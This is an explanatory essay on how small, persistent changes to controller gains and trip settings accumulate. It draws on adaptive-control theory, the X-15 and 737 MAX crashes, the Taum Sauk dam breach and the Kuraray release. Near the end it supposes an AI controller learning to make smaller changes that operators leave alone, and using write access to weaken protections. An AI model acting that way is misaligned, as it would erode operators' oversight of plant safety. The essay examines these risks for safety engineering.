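Suppose a cautious AI controller uses a gain of k while the temperature is moving away from the setpoint and 2k while it is coming back. The lower gain lets the temperature move further away, and the higher gain brings it back faster. Without damping, the temperature would pass the setpoint √2 times as fast as on the previous pass. Suppose damping shrinks each half-swing by 20% at a constant k and by 15% at a constant 2k. When the gain alternates, damping shrinks each half-swing by about 17%, so each is 1.41 · 0.83 = 1.17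 times the last. After ten half-swings, a swing of 1 °C has grown to nearly 5 °C, whereas at a constant k it would have shrunk to 0.1 °C.

Waiting between writes prevents this. Suppose that after any gain change a disturbance is never more than c · e^(−t/T) times its original size, where c allows for some growth at first and T is the time constant of the decay. If the writes are at least Δ apart, the disturbance shrinks from one write to the next as long as

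Δ > T · ln c

With c = 4 and the quick reactor loop's time constant of 30 seconds, a wait of 42 seconds is enough.

This is the basic form of a slow-variation guarantee, and it requires the same c and T to hold for every gain the controller may use. Close to the edge of stability, disturbances take longer to decay, so T and the required wait grow without limit. A gain that gradually moves towards that edge therefore undermines the guarantee, however carefully the writes are spaced. The guarantee also covers only stability, so a loop that meets the condition may still control the temperature badly.

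### Drift at any speed

In another failure, the fast loop behaves well at first, but the gain drifts. This problem preoccupied researchers in adaptive control in the 1980s. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, Rohrs and colleagues pointed out in 1982 that the standard adaptation rules, including those with stability proofs, were not robust to bounded disturbances or to dynamics missing from the designers' model.

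The simplest version resembles the alarm ratchet. Let a rule raise the reactor's gain whenever there is an error:

dK/dt = γ · e²

With a perfect sensor and no disturbances, the gain should rise until the loop removes the error, then stop. But the squared error is never negative, so measurement noise can only push the gain up. If the noise has a mean square of 0.04 °C² and γ is 0.05 (with time in minutes), the gain rises by 0.002 a minute. At that rate, it goes from 2 to the oscillation limit of 6.4 in about 37 hours.

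Parameters can drift even without noise. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, separated an adaptive system into a fast part, which contains the ordinary signals, and a slow part, which contains the parameters. They proved that the fast part remains stable if adaptation is slow enough. The parameters can still drift away, however slow the adaptation is.

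A single sine wave shows why. Suppose a parameter is wrong by θ, and the signal that it multiplies varies as sin(ωt). The mistake produces an error in the output, also a sine wave, with size h · θ and a phase lag φ. The rule multiplies the signal by the error and moves the parameter in the opposite direction, at a speed set by ε. The average of sin(ωt) · sin(ωt − φ) over a cycle is half the cosine of φ, so on average

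dθ/dt = −(ε/2) · h · cos φ · θ

If the lag is less than a quarter of a cycle (90°), the cosine is positive and the mistake shrinks. If the lag is between 90° and 270°, the cosine is negative and the mistake grows, because the mistake's effect arrives so late that the rule corrects in the wrong direction. Reducing ε slows the drift but cannot reverse it. For signals with many frequencies, Kokotovic and colleagues derive a criterion that weighs the signal energy at helpful frequencies against that at harmful ones.

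Åström gave a striking example in 1989. A rule adjusts a single gain whose correct value is 1, using a model that leaves out a lag sixteen times faster than the one it includes. For a sine wave of frequency ω, the rule settles at

(256 + ω²) / (16 · (16 − ω²))

The rule settles at 1.07 at ω = 1, 2.4 at ω = 3 and 21.5 at ω = 3.9, and it is unstable at ω = 4.1. The older MIT rule, which multiplies the error by the model's output instead of the raw command, gives 1.06 at ω = 3.9 and 1.07 at ω = 4.1. The rule that failed would have been stable at any speed of adaptation if the model had been exact, and Åström concluded that analysis of the ideal case can be quite misleading.

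An AI controller that retunes a loop may have no written adaptation rule that an engineer could check against this criterion. Slow writes would still protect the fast loop as long as its gains stay in a safe range, but some other mechanism has to keep them in that range.

### Projection, dead zones and leakage

One group of remedies changes the adaptation rule. Projection keeps a parameter within a fixed set of permitted values by replacing any value outside the set with the nearest one inside it. With a set from 1.5 to 3, the reactor's noise-driven gain climbs to 3 and stays there. Projection is a form of the cap on distance from a baseline, and in a plant it would be a limit on total change that the AI controller cannot alter. It limits the drift but doesn't remove the cause, so a gain that stays at the edge of its set for days is worth investigating. If the process changes and needs a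 gain of 3.5, projection also prevents the controller from reaching it until people review the set.

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. If the reactor's noise never exceeds 0.4 °C and the rule ignores errors below 0.5 °C, noise alone can no longer raise the gain. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe learning algorithms with a dead zone that V. A. Yakubovich published in the 1960s and later extended to adaptive control. However, persistent errors below 0.5 °C never lead to better tuning. The threshold must also stay above the noise, so the drift can restart if a deteriorating sensor becomes noisier.

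Leakage pulls the parameter continually towards a nominal value K₀:

dK/dt = γ · e² − σ · (K − K₀)

The gain settles where the two terms balance on average, at K₀ + γ · avg(e²)/σ. With K₀ = 2 and σ = 0.01 per minute, the reactor's gain settles at 2.2 instead of climbing to 6.4. But if the mean square of the noise rises tenfold, the gain settles at 4, outside the accepted range, so leakage alone gives no fixed bound. Leakage also removes useful adjustments, halving them in about 69 minutes once the error has gone. Annaswamy and Fradkov liken modified adaptation rules to regularisation in machine learning, which includes techniques such as penalising large weights.

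Kokotovic and colleagues suggest filtering the signals so that harmful frequencies have less influence on the parameters. This addresses the cause of the drift, but the designer must know roughly where those frequencies lie, which depends on dynamics the designer did not model.

The alarm ratchet can be stopped without such knowledge. If the limit also falls by 0.1 °C a day whenever it is above 160 °C, it stops climbing at about 164 °C, because at that level raises of 1 °C come roughly every ten days and the daily reductions cancel them.

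## Accident evidence from aircraft: the X-15 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Equations can show that gains drift and small steps add up. Aircraft accidents provide some of the best evidence of whether this happens in real machines with competent engineers around them, because investigators study crashes closely and often have a second-by-second record of what the controller did. An automatic controller on one X-15 rocket plane adjusted its own gains, and another on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the tail in steps that stayed in place until something reversed them. Both contributed to fatal crashes. Neither was a learned AI model. The X-15's controller was an electronic system designed around 1960, and the 737's was a fixed function in the flight software. These accidents can therefore show what persistent changes do to a machine, but not how an AI model would decide to make them.

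### How the MH-96 set its own gains

The X-15 was a research aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet and glide back, all in about twelve minutes. A tail surface that turns the aircraft sharply in dense air does almost nothing at the top of such a flight, so the best gain changes greatly during the flight. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s, while the third had the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, which set them automatically.

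NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and the controller multiplied the difference between the commanded and measured rates by a gain. A higher gain makes the aircraft follow commands more closely, so the MH-96 kept raising the gain until the loop was on the verge of oscillating. NASA calls the gain at that point the critical gain. For the reactor, the equivalent would be to run at a gain of about 6.4, the oscillation limit found in the relay test, instead of 2.

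To detect oscillation, the MH-96 filtered a control signal so that only frequencies near the loop's natural frequency remained, and compared their size with a fixed threshold. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as

y = |filtered control signal| − k_set

The gain rose when y was negative and fell when y was positive. This works only if a strong signal in that frequency band always means the loop is close to instability, and a weak one always means it is not.

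Neither was always true in flight. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all put signals into the band, which drove the gain too low. Very large, slow commands pushed the electronics to their limits, which hid the small oscillation, so the gain rose past the critical value. The loop then became unstable, and the tail surfaces swung back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, in a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle.

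### The record over 65 flights

The system flew 65 times, and NASA counts only two persistent failures that affected its performance. Maintenance technicians found eight more failed components, none of which had affected performance in flight. One reason was that the controller had two channels, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. This helped in flight, but the self-adjusting gain could also hide a fault from the pilot.

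Opinions differed on how useful the adaptive system was. During re-entry, its high gain damped out most of the oscillation before aerodynamic forces built up. An X-15 pilot quoted by NASA called the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in that phase and in ballistic flight. In most other phases, pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft similarly. Thompson and Welsh questioned whether ordinary aircraft needed an adaptive system, since fixed gains had proved satisfactory beyond Mach 6.

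There were also warnings. In 1962 Neil Armstrong strayed far from his planned course on the fourth test flight with the MH-96. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, recount that he was pushing the stick to lower the nose while a mode that held the angle of attack opposed him. NASA reports that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two other flights. On one of them, a modest pitch command triggered this because the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and the pitch loop used all their available movement, leaving none for roll.

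### The last flight

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 on a planned climb to 250,000 feet. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The electrical noise reached the gain changer, which lowered the gains as it would have for a real oscillation.

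At lower altitudes this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets that steered the X-15 above the atmosphere. It switched them on when the average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%, since a high gain normally meant that the air was too thin for the tail to steer effectively. The electrical noise held the gain down even in thin air, so the automatic rockets stayed off for most of the time that Adams needed them, and no cockpit display alerted him. Plants can have the same problem if another program uses a loop's gain as a sign of operating conditions, because retuning the loop would also change what that program does.

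The nose drifted off course. Adams switched to a separate manual control for the rockets, but apparently misread an instrument that had two display modes, and turned the aircraft further from its heading. Ground controllers told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin. During the spin, his large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that normally reduced the gains, and all the gains rose to their maximum.

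The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, but the gains were still high. As it fell into denser air, the tail became more effective and the pitch gain should have dropped, but a limit cycle began seven seconds after the recovery. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees a second, so a full cycle took about 1.5 seconds. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle began, and Adams was killed.

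Throughout, the gain stayed within its designed limits. The maximum was suitable for near-vacuum but destructive in dense air, so a fixed cap gave no protection. The same problem can arise in a plant if engineers have accepted gains up to 3 for the reactor, and then a change in steam supply makes each point of valve opening heat it 2.5 times as strongly. The oscillation limit falls from 6.4 to about 2.6, so a gain of 3 is now unstable, although nobody has set a value outside the accepted range. Engineers therefore need to state the conditions under which a reviewed range holds.

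### How far the adaptive gains were to blame

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of control effectiveness on the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and began to roll rapidly, and the MH-96's gains went into a limit cycle. Dydek and colleagues concluded that the adaptive gains could not compensate for such a large change in the aircraft.

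They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that takes actuator limits into account. Let e be the difference between the aircraft's behaviour and the desired behaviour, and e_Δ the part that arises because an actuator has reached its limit. The new controller adapts only to

e_u = e − e_Δ

In a plant, this would mean that when the steam valve is already fully open, the temperature error that remains because it can't open further does not count as evidence that the gain is too low. With this controller, the simulated X-15 survived the same failure, and Dydek and colleagues wrote that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with it.

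The simulation does not support that strong a claim. They assumed the 80% loss and reconstructed the order of events from radio transcripts because, they wrote, recorded flight data were not available. But Thompson and Welsh had already published traces from the flight, including the pitch gain, and described a different sequence in which noise lowered the gains and the low gains turned off the rockets. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre and the recovery from the spin. The later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful and describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

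NASA reopened the case to settle what Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call lingering questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed. A companion paper, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, concentrates on failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and on how they affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues blame the start of the accident on the arcing, in equipment that managers had not required anyone to test for flight conditions. They think the flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the signs of malfunction appeared. (The three works share most of their authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

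On this account, the accident did not originate in the adaptive gains, but they could still have contributed to it. Barshi and colleagues still attribute the break-up to the limit cycle that the MH-96 produced, and they believe Adams would probably have prevented it if he had disengaged the system when he took manual control. Decades earlier, Thompson and Welsh had similarly concluded that the crash was not solely the fault of the adaptive concept, but that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical complications.

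The X-15 crash therefore strongly supports the fairly narrow claim that a controller setting its gain from an indirect sign of instability can move the gain the wrong way when something else creates or hides that sign. An AI controller that tuned the reactor by watching for temperature swings could go wrong in both ways, for example by lowering the gain in response to sensor noise. The crash is little evidence of how often this would happen, because it was one loss on one aircraft, and Dennehy and colleagues knew of no other fatal accident involving adaptive flight control. At many plants it is also possible to shut off the steam and wait, an option Adams did not have.

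### A limited step that could repeat

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The stabiliser is the large movable surface at the tail that trims the aircraft, so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling the column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface behind the stabiliser.

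Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and by less at high speed, where the tail is more effective. There was no limit on the total movement over repeated activations. According to FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set increment regardless of where it already was. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, releasing the switches reset MCAS. Five seconds later, if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

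Let s be how far the stabiliser is from its trimmed position in the nose-down direction. If MCAS adds m in each round and the pilot takes back p, then

sₙ = s₀ + n · (m − p)

With m = 2.5 and p = 2 degrees, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place after five rounds, even though the pilot has responded every time. To keep the total at zero, the pilot must restore the full 2.5 degrees in every round. The reset also made small corrections risky, because a brief tap on the switch permitted another full step while perhaps recovering only a fraction of a degree.

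Two crashes followed this pattern. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes both. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The FAA cites the Indonesian investigators' finding that a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor, so the error amounted to a persistent offset. MCAS activated more than twenty times in about six minutes. The crew countered every activation, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

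On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS activation. He fully reversed the second, but the shortfall from the first remained. The crew then apparently used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim. The stabiliser stayed where it was, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. Shortly before the crash, the flight recorder logged two brief trim inputs, consistent with someone having turned the system back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

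The stabiliser setting thus remained after MCAS was switched off, just as a gain rewritten by an AI controller remains after the controller is switched off. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same sensor error, used the same cutout switches, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely. So the cutout could work, provided that the crew also had the time and the means to undo the trim MCAS had applied.

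### What the safety assessment assumed

Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing rated the hazard of an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and immediately correct it with trim, and that they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued.

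In effect, this treated several activations as no worse than one. If the pilot fully restores the trim each time, p equals m in the formula above and every activation starts from the same trim setting. But the simulator tests did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause an activation, or the other warnings it would trigger. In both accidents, the crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and disagreeing speed and altitude readings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these would affect the pilots' response.

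Steps accumulated in the design of MCAS as well as in flight. Boeing first designed it for high speeds and later extended it to low ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. The panel found that the certification process for modified aircraft worked well for separate changes but "did not adequately address cumulative effects". Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator after a revision in 2016 but kept the same rating.

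The 737 cases are good evidence that limited steps accumulate in practice, and that a person who can reverse each step may not keep up. They are weaker evidence about self-modification, because moving the stabiliser is an ordinary action, like moving the reactor's steam valve, and MCAS never changed its own rule. MCAS also couldn't learn. If operators kept reversing an AI controller's changes, it might stop making them, or it might settle on smaller ones that operators tend to leave alone. We can't tell from these accidents which is more likely.

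### Limits on repetition and total movement

Before the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in 2020, Boeing changed three of the conditions that had let the steps build up.

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | One angle-of-attack sensor | Both sensors, with no activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| What permits another activation | The pilot releases the trim switch and the high reading continues | The angle of attack returns to a low value first |
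| Limit on the total | None based on the stabiliser's position | Commands stop at a position that leaves the pilot enough elevator control |

The sensor comparison would have prevented the activations on both accident flights, where the readings differed by 20 and 59 degrees. It would miss a 5-degree error, or a larger one that affected both sensors equally. Under the limit on repetition, a pilot's correction no longer allows another step. A faulty reading that kept swinging between high and low could still allow a new activation each time, so the limit on total movement also matters.

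That last limit starts from what the pilot needs to keep control. The FAA required that the pilot be able to control the aircraft with the column alone, even after the largest input MCAS could make. A plant could set its limits in the same way. If the reactor can heat up by 2 °C a minute and the operator needs four minutes between the alarm and the 170 °C trip, the alarm limit must never exceed 162 °C, however many small, individually reasonable changes an AI controller proposes. If the operator lowers the limit again, this should not count as permission for the controller to raise it.

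## Accident evidence from plants: the Taum Sauk reservoir

Changes to a control system at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri, all made by people, built up over about a year. The plant pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir, usually at night, and generates electricity by letting it flow back down. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir and the dam failed. The fullest account is the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the plant.

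### The reservoir and its instruments

The dam was a ring of rock about 6,560 feet long, topped by a concrete wall 10 feet high. It had no spillway, so the only way to prevent an overflow was to stop the pumps in time. The rock had settled unevenly since 1963, and the wall had sunk with it. In November 2004 AmerenUE, the utility that owned the plant, measured the lowest wall panel at an elevation of 1596.99 feet. The wall was about a foot higher near the level instruments.

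That autumn AmerenUE lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and replaced the level instruments. Three transducers near the bottom measured water pressure. An industrial computer averaged their readings to calculate the water level, and stopped the pumps when the level was high enough. Two probes near the top, called Hi and Hi-Hi, provided a separate backup trip that stopped the pumps if water touched either one.

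Switching to the new instruments cut the margin below the top of the wall by about a foot, even before anyone adjusted them. The old gauge had sunk about a foot along with the wall, so when operators filled the reservoir to "1596 feet", the water was really at 1595. The new instruments gave true elevations, but AmerenUE kept the normal full level at 1596, so the water now stood a foot closer to the top.

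### Seven changes

Employees and contractors then made these changes:

| Date | Change | What it altered | Reason given | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2004 | Probes must stay wet for 60 seconds | Protection | False trips | Email and program, but no reason for choosing 60 seconds |
| December 2004 or later | Hi probe raised from 1596.0 to 1596.7 and then 1597.4 feet | Protection | False trips, probably from waves | A drawing shows 1596.7; no record of the move to 1597.4 |
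| 15 February 2005 | Both probes must be wet, not just one | Protection | Possibly to match the low-level probes | Program only |
| 16 September 2005 | Mistyped tag disconnects one pump from the probes | Protection | None (a mistake) | Unnoticed until after the accident |
| 27 September 2005 | One transducer dropped from the average | Perception | It disagreed with the other two | Email and program |
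| 27 September 2005 | 0.4 feet added to the average | Perception | The water looked higher than the reading | Email and program |
| 7 October 2005 | Last pump stops at 1594 feet instead of 1596 | Operation | Loose instrument pipes | Email |

The original probe settings did have a problem. The Hi probe was at 1596.0 feet, exactly where the last pump normally stopped, so a small wave could trip it. Two weeks after the reservoir returned to service, the probe stopped a pump when the level reading was 1595.0 feet. The next day, the contractor who programmed the system added the 60-second delay. AmerenUE could instead have lowered the normal full level, which would have meant storing less water.

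FERC thought a 10-second timer would have been better, because a wave would probably touch a probe for only a few seconds. The computer also checked the probes thousands of times a second and restarted the timer if it found one dry. In choppy water, a probe could therefore be wet most of the time without causing a trip.

Requiring both probes to be wet also reduced false trips, but it let one failed probe disable the backup. False trips had led the contractor to make this change to the low-level probes, which protect the plant when it is generating. For the high-level pair, his only explanation was the "hypothesis" that he had wanted the two pairs to work the same way.

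The mistyped tag was a smaller mistake. The program for the second pump used the signal name "TSComWmgUrsLvlCtrl" instead of "TSComWmgUrsLvlSwCtrl", so it never received the probes' signal. The pump's normal stop did not depend on the probes, so the error did not show in daily operation. Contractors had tested the probes by lowering them into the water, but they did this in February, seven months before the mistake.

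### Correcting a sensor that was moving

On 25 September 2005, wind from the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall, but the probes gave no signal. An internal email compared the scene to Niagara Falls. Two days later, in calm conditions, the plant superintendent climbed onto a vehicle to look over a low part of the wall and saw the water four inches from the top. The instruments showed 1596 feet, but the true level was probably nearer 1596.7 feet.

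A colleague then dropped one transducer from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result, which brought the reading to 1596.6. The superintendent wrote in the email that the discarded transducer read a foot higher than the other two. If so, removing it should have lowered the average by about a third of a foot, but the average rose by 0.2 feet, so the discarded transducer may have been reading low.

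The 0.4-foot offset was reasonable in one respect, because it rested on evidence from outside the signal, and it made the pumps stop earlier. However, an offset can only correct a constant error, and this error was growing. In early October staff found that the plastic pipes holding the transducers had come loose and were bending sideways. The designers had avoided bolting the pipes through the new liner because doing so might have caused leaks. As the pipes bent, they pulled the transducers upwards, so there was less water above them and the reading fell.

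The program also subtracted much larger corrections, 9.38 and 2.4 feet, from the readings of the two remaining transducers, according to *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, an independent panel's report (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006). Tests after the accident showed that these transducers read only 7.86 and 0.85 feet too high. If they had been at their designed height, the corrections would have made the level reading about 1.5 feet too low. The test report gave no basis for the corrections, and the panel left open whether someone had chosen them to match the actual water level.

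Removing a suspect sensor can also make an average more sensitive to the next fault, because each remaining sensor gets more weight. In cold-water tests, one of the two remaining transducers read about 7 feet too high, which would have raised an average of three readings by 2.4 feet and an average of two by 3.6. This error would have stopped the pumps early, so it can't explain the overflow.

### A precaution and a missed warning

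Because of the loose pipes, AmerenUE lowered the last pump's stopping point to 1594 feet on 7 October, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", in the words of an internal email. This was an ordinary setpoint change in the safe direction, but it would keep the water below the lowest panel only while the reading was less than 3 feet too low, and the pipes could still move. Staff checked the level by eye once a week. They had the repair materials by 23 November, but had trouble booking a diver and put the work off until spring.

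Another email that day contained a clue that the backup no longer worked. An engineer reported that the Hi and Hi-Hi probes were 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall, and that the Hi probe should therefore have detected the high water on 27 September. It had not, because the superintendent's measurement came from a low section of the wall, while the probes hung where the wall stood at about 1598 feet. The Hi probe was 5 inches above the top of the lowest panel, so the reservoir would overflow before the water reached the probe. The engineer offered to lower the probes, but they were still at the same height after the accident.

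### The night of the breach

At about 11:20 p.m. on 13 December, with both pumps running, the level reading suddenly fell by at least 1.5 feet. It then rose only about a foot in 20 minutes, when the pumps should have raised it about 3 feet. The transducers had probably moved up again. FERC notes that the control system recorded the rate of rise but had no alarm for an implausible rate. As at Texas City, a material-balance discrepancy was missed.

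A pressure gauge in the power station could have served as a second check. Hendron and colleagues report that it showed a level 4.2 feet higher than the transducers did that morning. But the gap between the two readings had varied with the water temperature during the year, so an alarm on it would have been hard to set.

According to St. Louis Public Radio (2007), no staff were on site. One pump stopped automatically at about 4:40 a.m. At 5:15 an operator at another plant stopped the second by hand when the level reading was 1593.7 feet, just short of the automatic limit. The water was actually at about 1597.7 feet and already flowing over the wall.

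The overflow washed away the rock at the base of the wall and opened a 656-foot breach in the dam. The flow reached 273,000 cubic feet per second within ten minutes, and the reservoir emptied in 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons of water swept through a state park and destroyed the home of its superintendent. Courthouse News reports that the superintendent's family of five was injured, nobody died, and Ameren paid $40 million for the clean-up.

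The dam's construction contributed to the failure along with the settings. Hendron and colleagues found that the rock at Taum Sauk contained up to 45% sand, which made the dam's steep slopes easy to erode. Pumps also overfilled the reservoir at Cabin Creek in Colorado, which likewise had no spillway, but that dam survived. Its builders had used cleaner rock, compacted it and given the dam gentler slopes.

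### Whether the original logic would have prevented it

Both probes worked when investigators tested them afterwards. FERC estimated that the water had reached the Hi probe but that the pump kept running because the program required both probes to be wet. If one wet probe had been enough to trigger a shutdown, with a 10-second delay, the Hi probe would have stopped the pump and kept at least 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall.

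That would still have left the water 5 inches above the lowest panel, but that panel survived around 8 inches of overflow that night. The dam broke at another section, where Hendron and colleagues put the top of the wall at 1597.4 to 1597.5 feet, about where the water would have stopped. The original logic might therefore have saved the dam, although estimates of the peak level differ by several inches, which is more than the margin.

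The effects of the probe height, the delay and the logic can be compared using FERC's estimate that one pump raised the water by about 0.75 inches a minute. Ignoring waves and any overflow, the pump would have stopped at these levels:

| Height of Hi and Hi-Hi probes | Either wet for 10 seconds | Either wet for 60 seconds | Both wet for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1596.0 and 1596.2 feet | 1596.01 feet | 1596.06 feet | 1596.26 feet |
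| 1596.7 and 1596.9 feet | 1596.71 feet | 1596.76 feet | 1596.96 feet |
| 1597.4 and 1597.66 feet | 1597.41 feet | 1597.46 feet | 1597.72 feet |

With the probes at their original height, even the slowest logic would have stopped the water almost 9 inches below the lowest panel. At the intermediate height, that margin would have been less than half an inch, and at the final height none of the three versions of the logic could have prevented an overflow. The probe height was therefore the most important change. Someone who reviewed only the delay would have seen it reduce the margin by less than an inch, and someone who reviewed only the both-probes rule would have seen a reduction of about 2.5 inches, neither of which was dangerous at the original probe height.

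### Who raised the probes, and when

This is unclear from the records. In an email of 2 December 2004, the contractor described going to the reservoir to "pull up the Hi level Warrick sensors to 1596.5". Comments in the software and a drawing give slightly different heights. The contractor later told FERC's investigators that he had changed only the programs and directed the plant's workers to make any physical changes.

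In another account, the Missouri Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, found that a Taum Sauk manager and the contractor had moved the probes to their final height a year before the collapse without documenting it, according to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC*. An AmerenUE engineer thought they had probably done so because waves were causing false alarms.

The state Highway Patrol also interviewed employees. According to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007), they told investigators that the probes were so high that water never touched them. The Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* reports that the motive was to keep the plant running at full capacity. This does not necessarily conflict with the engineer's explanation, since a false trip also stops the plant from filling the reservoir.

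It is also unclear whether the probes rose in two steps or one. AmerenUE's vice president of power operations told Hendron and colleagues that the probes may never have been at 1596.7 feet. Each probe cable had only two bands of marking tape, 18 inches apart, roughly the distance between the original and final heights. If he was right, the probes are an example of a single large, unrecorded change rather than creep. Employees removed the probes on the day of the collapse, which the state's top dam safety official said they should not have done.

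### Changes without a common record

FERC found no formal, robust process for controlling changes to the plant's software and no formal testing programme. Whoever made a change tested it as much as they thought necessary. Most changes left some trace, but the traces were scattered across emails, program comments and drawings. Nobody seems to have checked all the changes together against the height of the wall.

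The regulator also missed chances. In December 2004 AmerenUE sent it a drawing that showed the probes at 1596.7 and 1596.9 feet, the second about an inch below the lowest panel. In March 2005 the regulator accepted the final construction report without comment. AmerenUE did not report the September overflow, the offset or the lower stopping point, and the regulator learned of them only after the dam failed.

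### A disabled interlock at Kuraray

The US Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) documents a similar combination at a chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas. In May 2018 operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. A valve that should have been open was closed, and while looking for the problem, the operators disabled an interlock that would have reduced the pressure automatically. They then continued the startup without turning the interlock back on.

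Two other changes reduced the safety margin. The written procedure limited the pressure to 495 psi (pounds per square inch) while operators were heating the reactor and adding ethylene, but managers' nightly instructions set a target of 595 psi. The company had also disabled a high-pressure alarm at 690 psi and two low-temperature alarms to reduce the number of alarms. Operators still received about 160 alarms an hour that morning.

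Cold liquid ethylene collected in the reactor overnight, and nobody noticed the low temperature for eight hours. When operators warmed the reactor, some of the liquid turned to gas and the pressure rose. The relief valve opened at about 740 psi and released 2,347 pounds of ethylene towards people working nearby. Welding probably ignited it, and 23 workers were injured.

The missing interlock mattered because the pressure passed the limit at which it should have acted. It is less clear whether the 690 psi alarm would have helped. Operators had not treated other high-pressure alarms as an emergency, because they had forgotten that this reactor's relief valve opened 410 psi lower than those on the plant's other three reactors. The low-temperature alarms might have been more useful, since they could have revealed the liquid hours earlier. The CSB identified the main cause of the injuries as the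 relief pipe, which pointed horizontally towards an area where people worked.

### What the cases can show about AI controllers

People made all these changes, so the two cases, like the aircraft accidents, show what such changes do but not how likely an AI controller would be to make them. The Taum Sauk case also helps show which kinds of access matter. An AI controller with full write access to the plant's computers could have changed the delay, the logic, the average, the offset and the stopping point. It could not have raised the probes, because someone had to go to the reservoir and move them. With the probes at their original height, the delay and the both-probes rule would not have let the water reach the top of the wall. If the trip height had been a stored number, as many trip thresholds are, the AI controller could have made the most damaging change too.

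## Experiments with AI systems that tune or redesign controllers

In the accidents, people or fixed programs changed the settings. Researchers have also let language models choose them, mostly in simulation and occasionally on laboratory equipment. None of the experiments described here used a working industrial process.

A model that picks a reactor controller's gain before startup has helped to design the controller if engineers then lock the value. If the model can keep changing the gain while the reactor runs, that is functional self-modification. Most of the experiments stop at design, so they show how well models tune but provide little evidence about what happens when a model keeps tuning during operation.

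### One tuning loop, from proposal to acceptance

Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, tested language models on 200 simulated processes. Each process has a dead time, which is the delay before it shows any response to the controller. The models could write the three gains of a PID controller, which is a PI controller with an extra term for how fast the error is changing:

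u = K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dτ + K_d · de/dt

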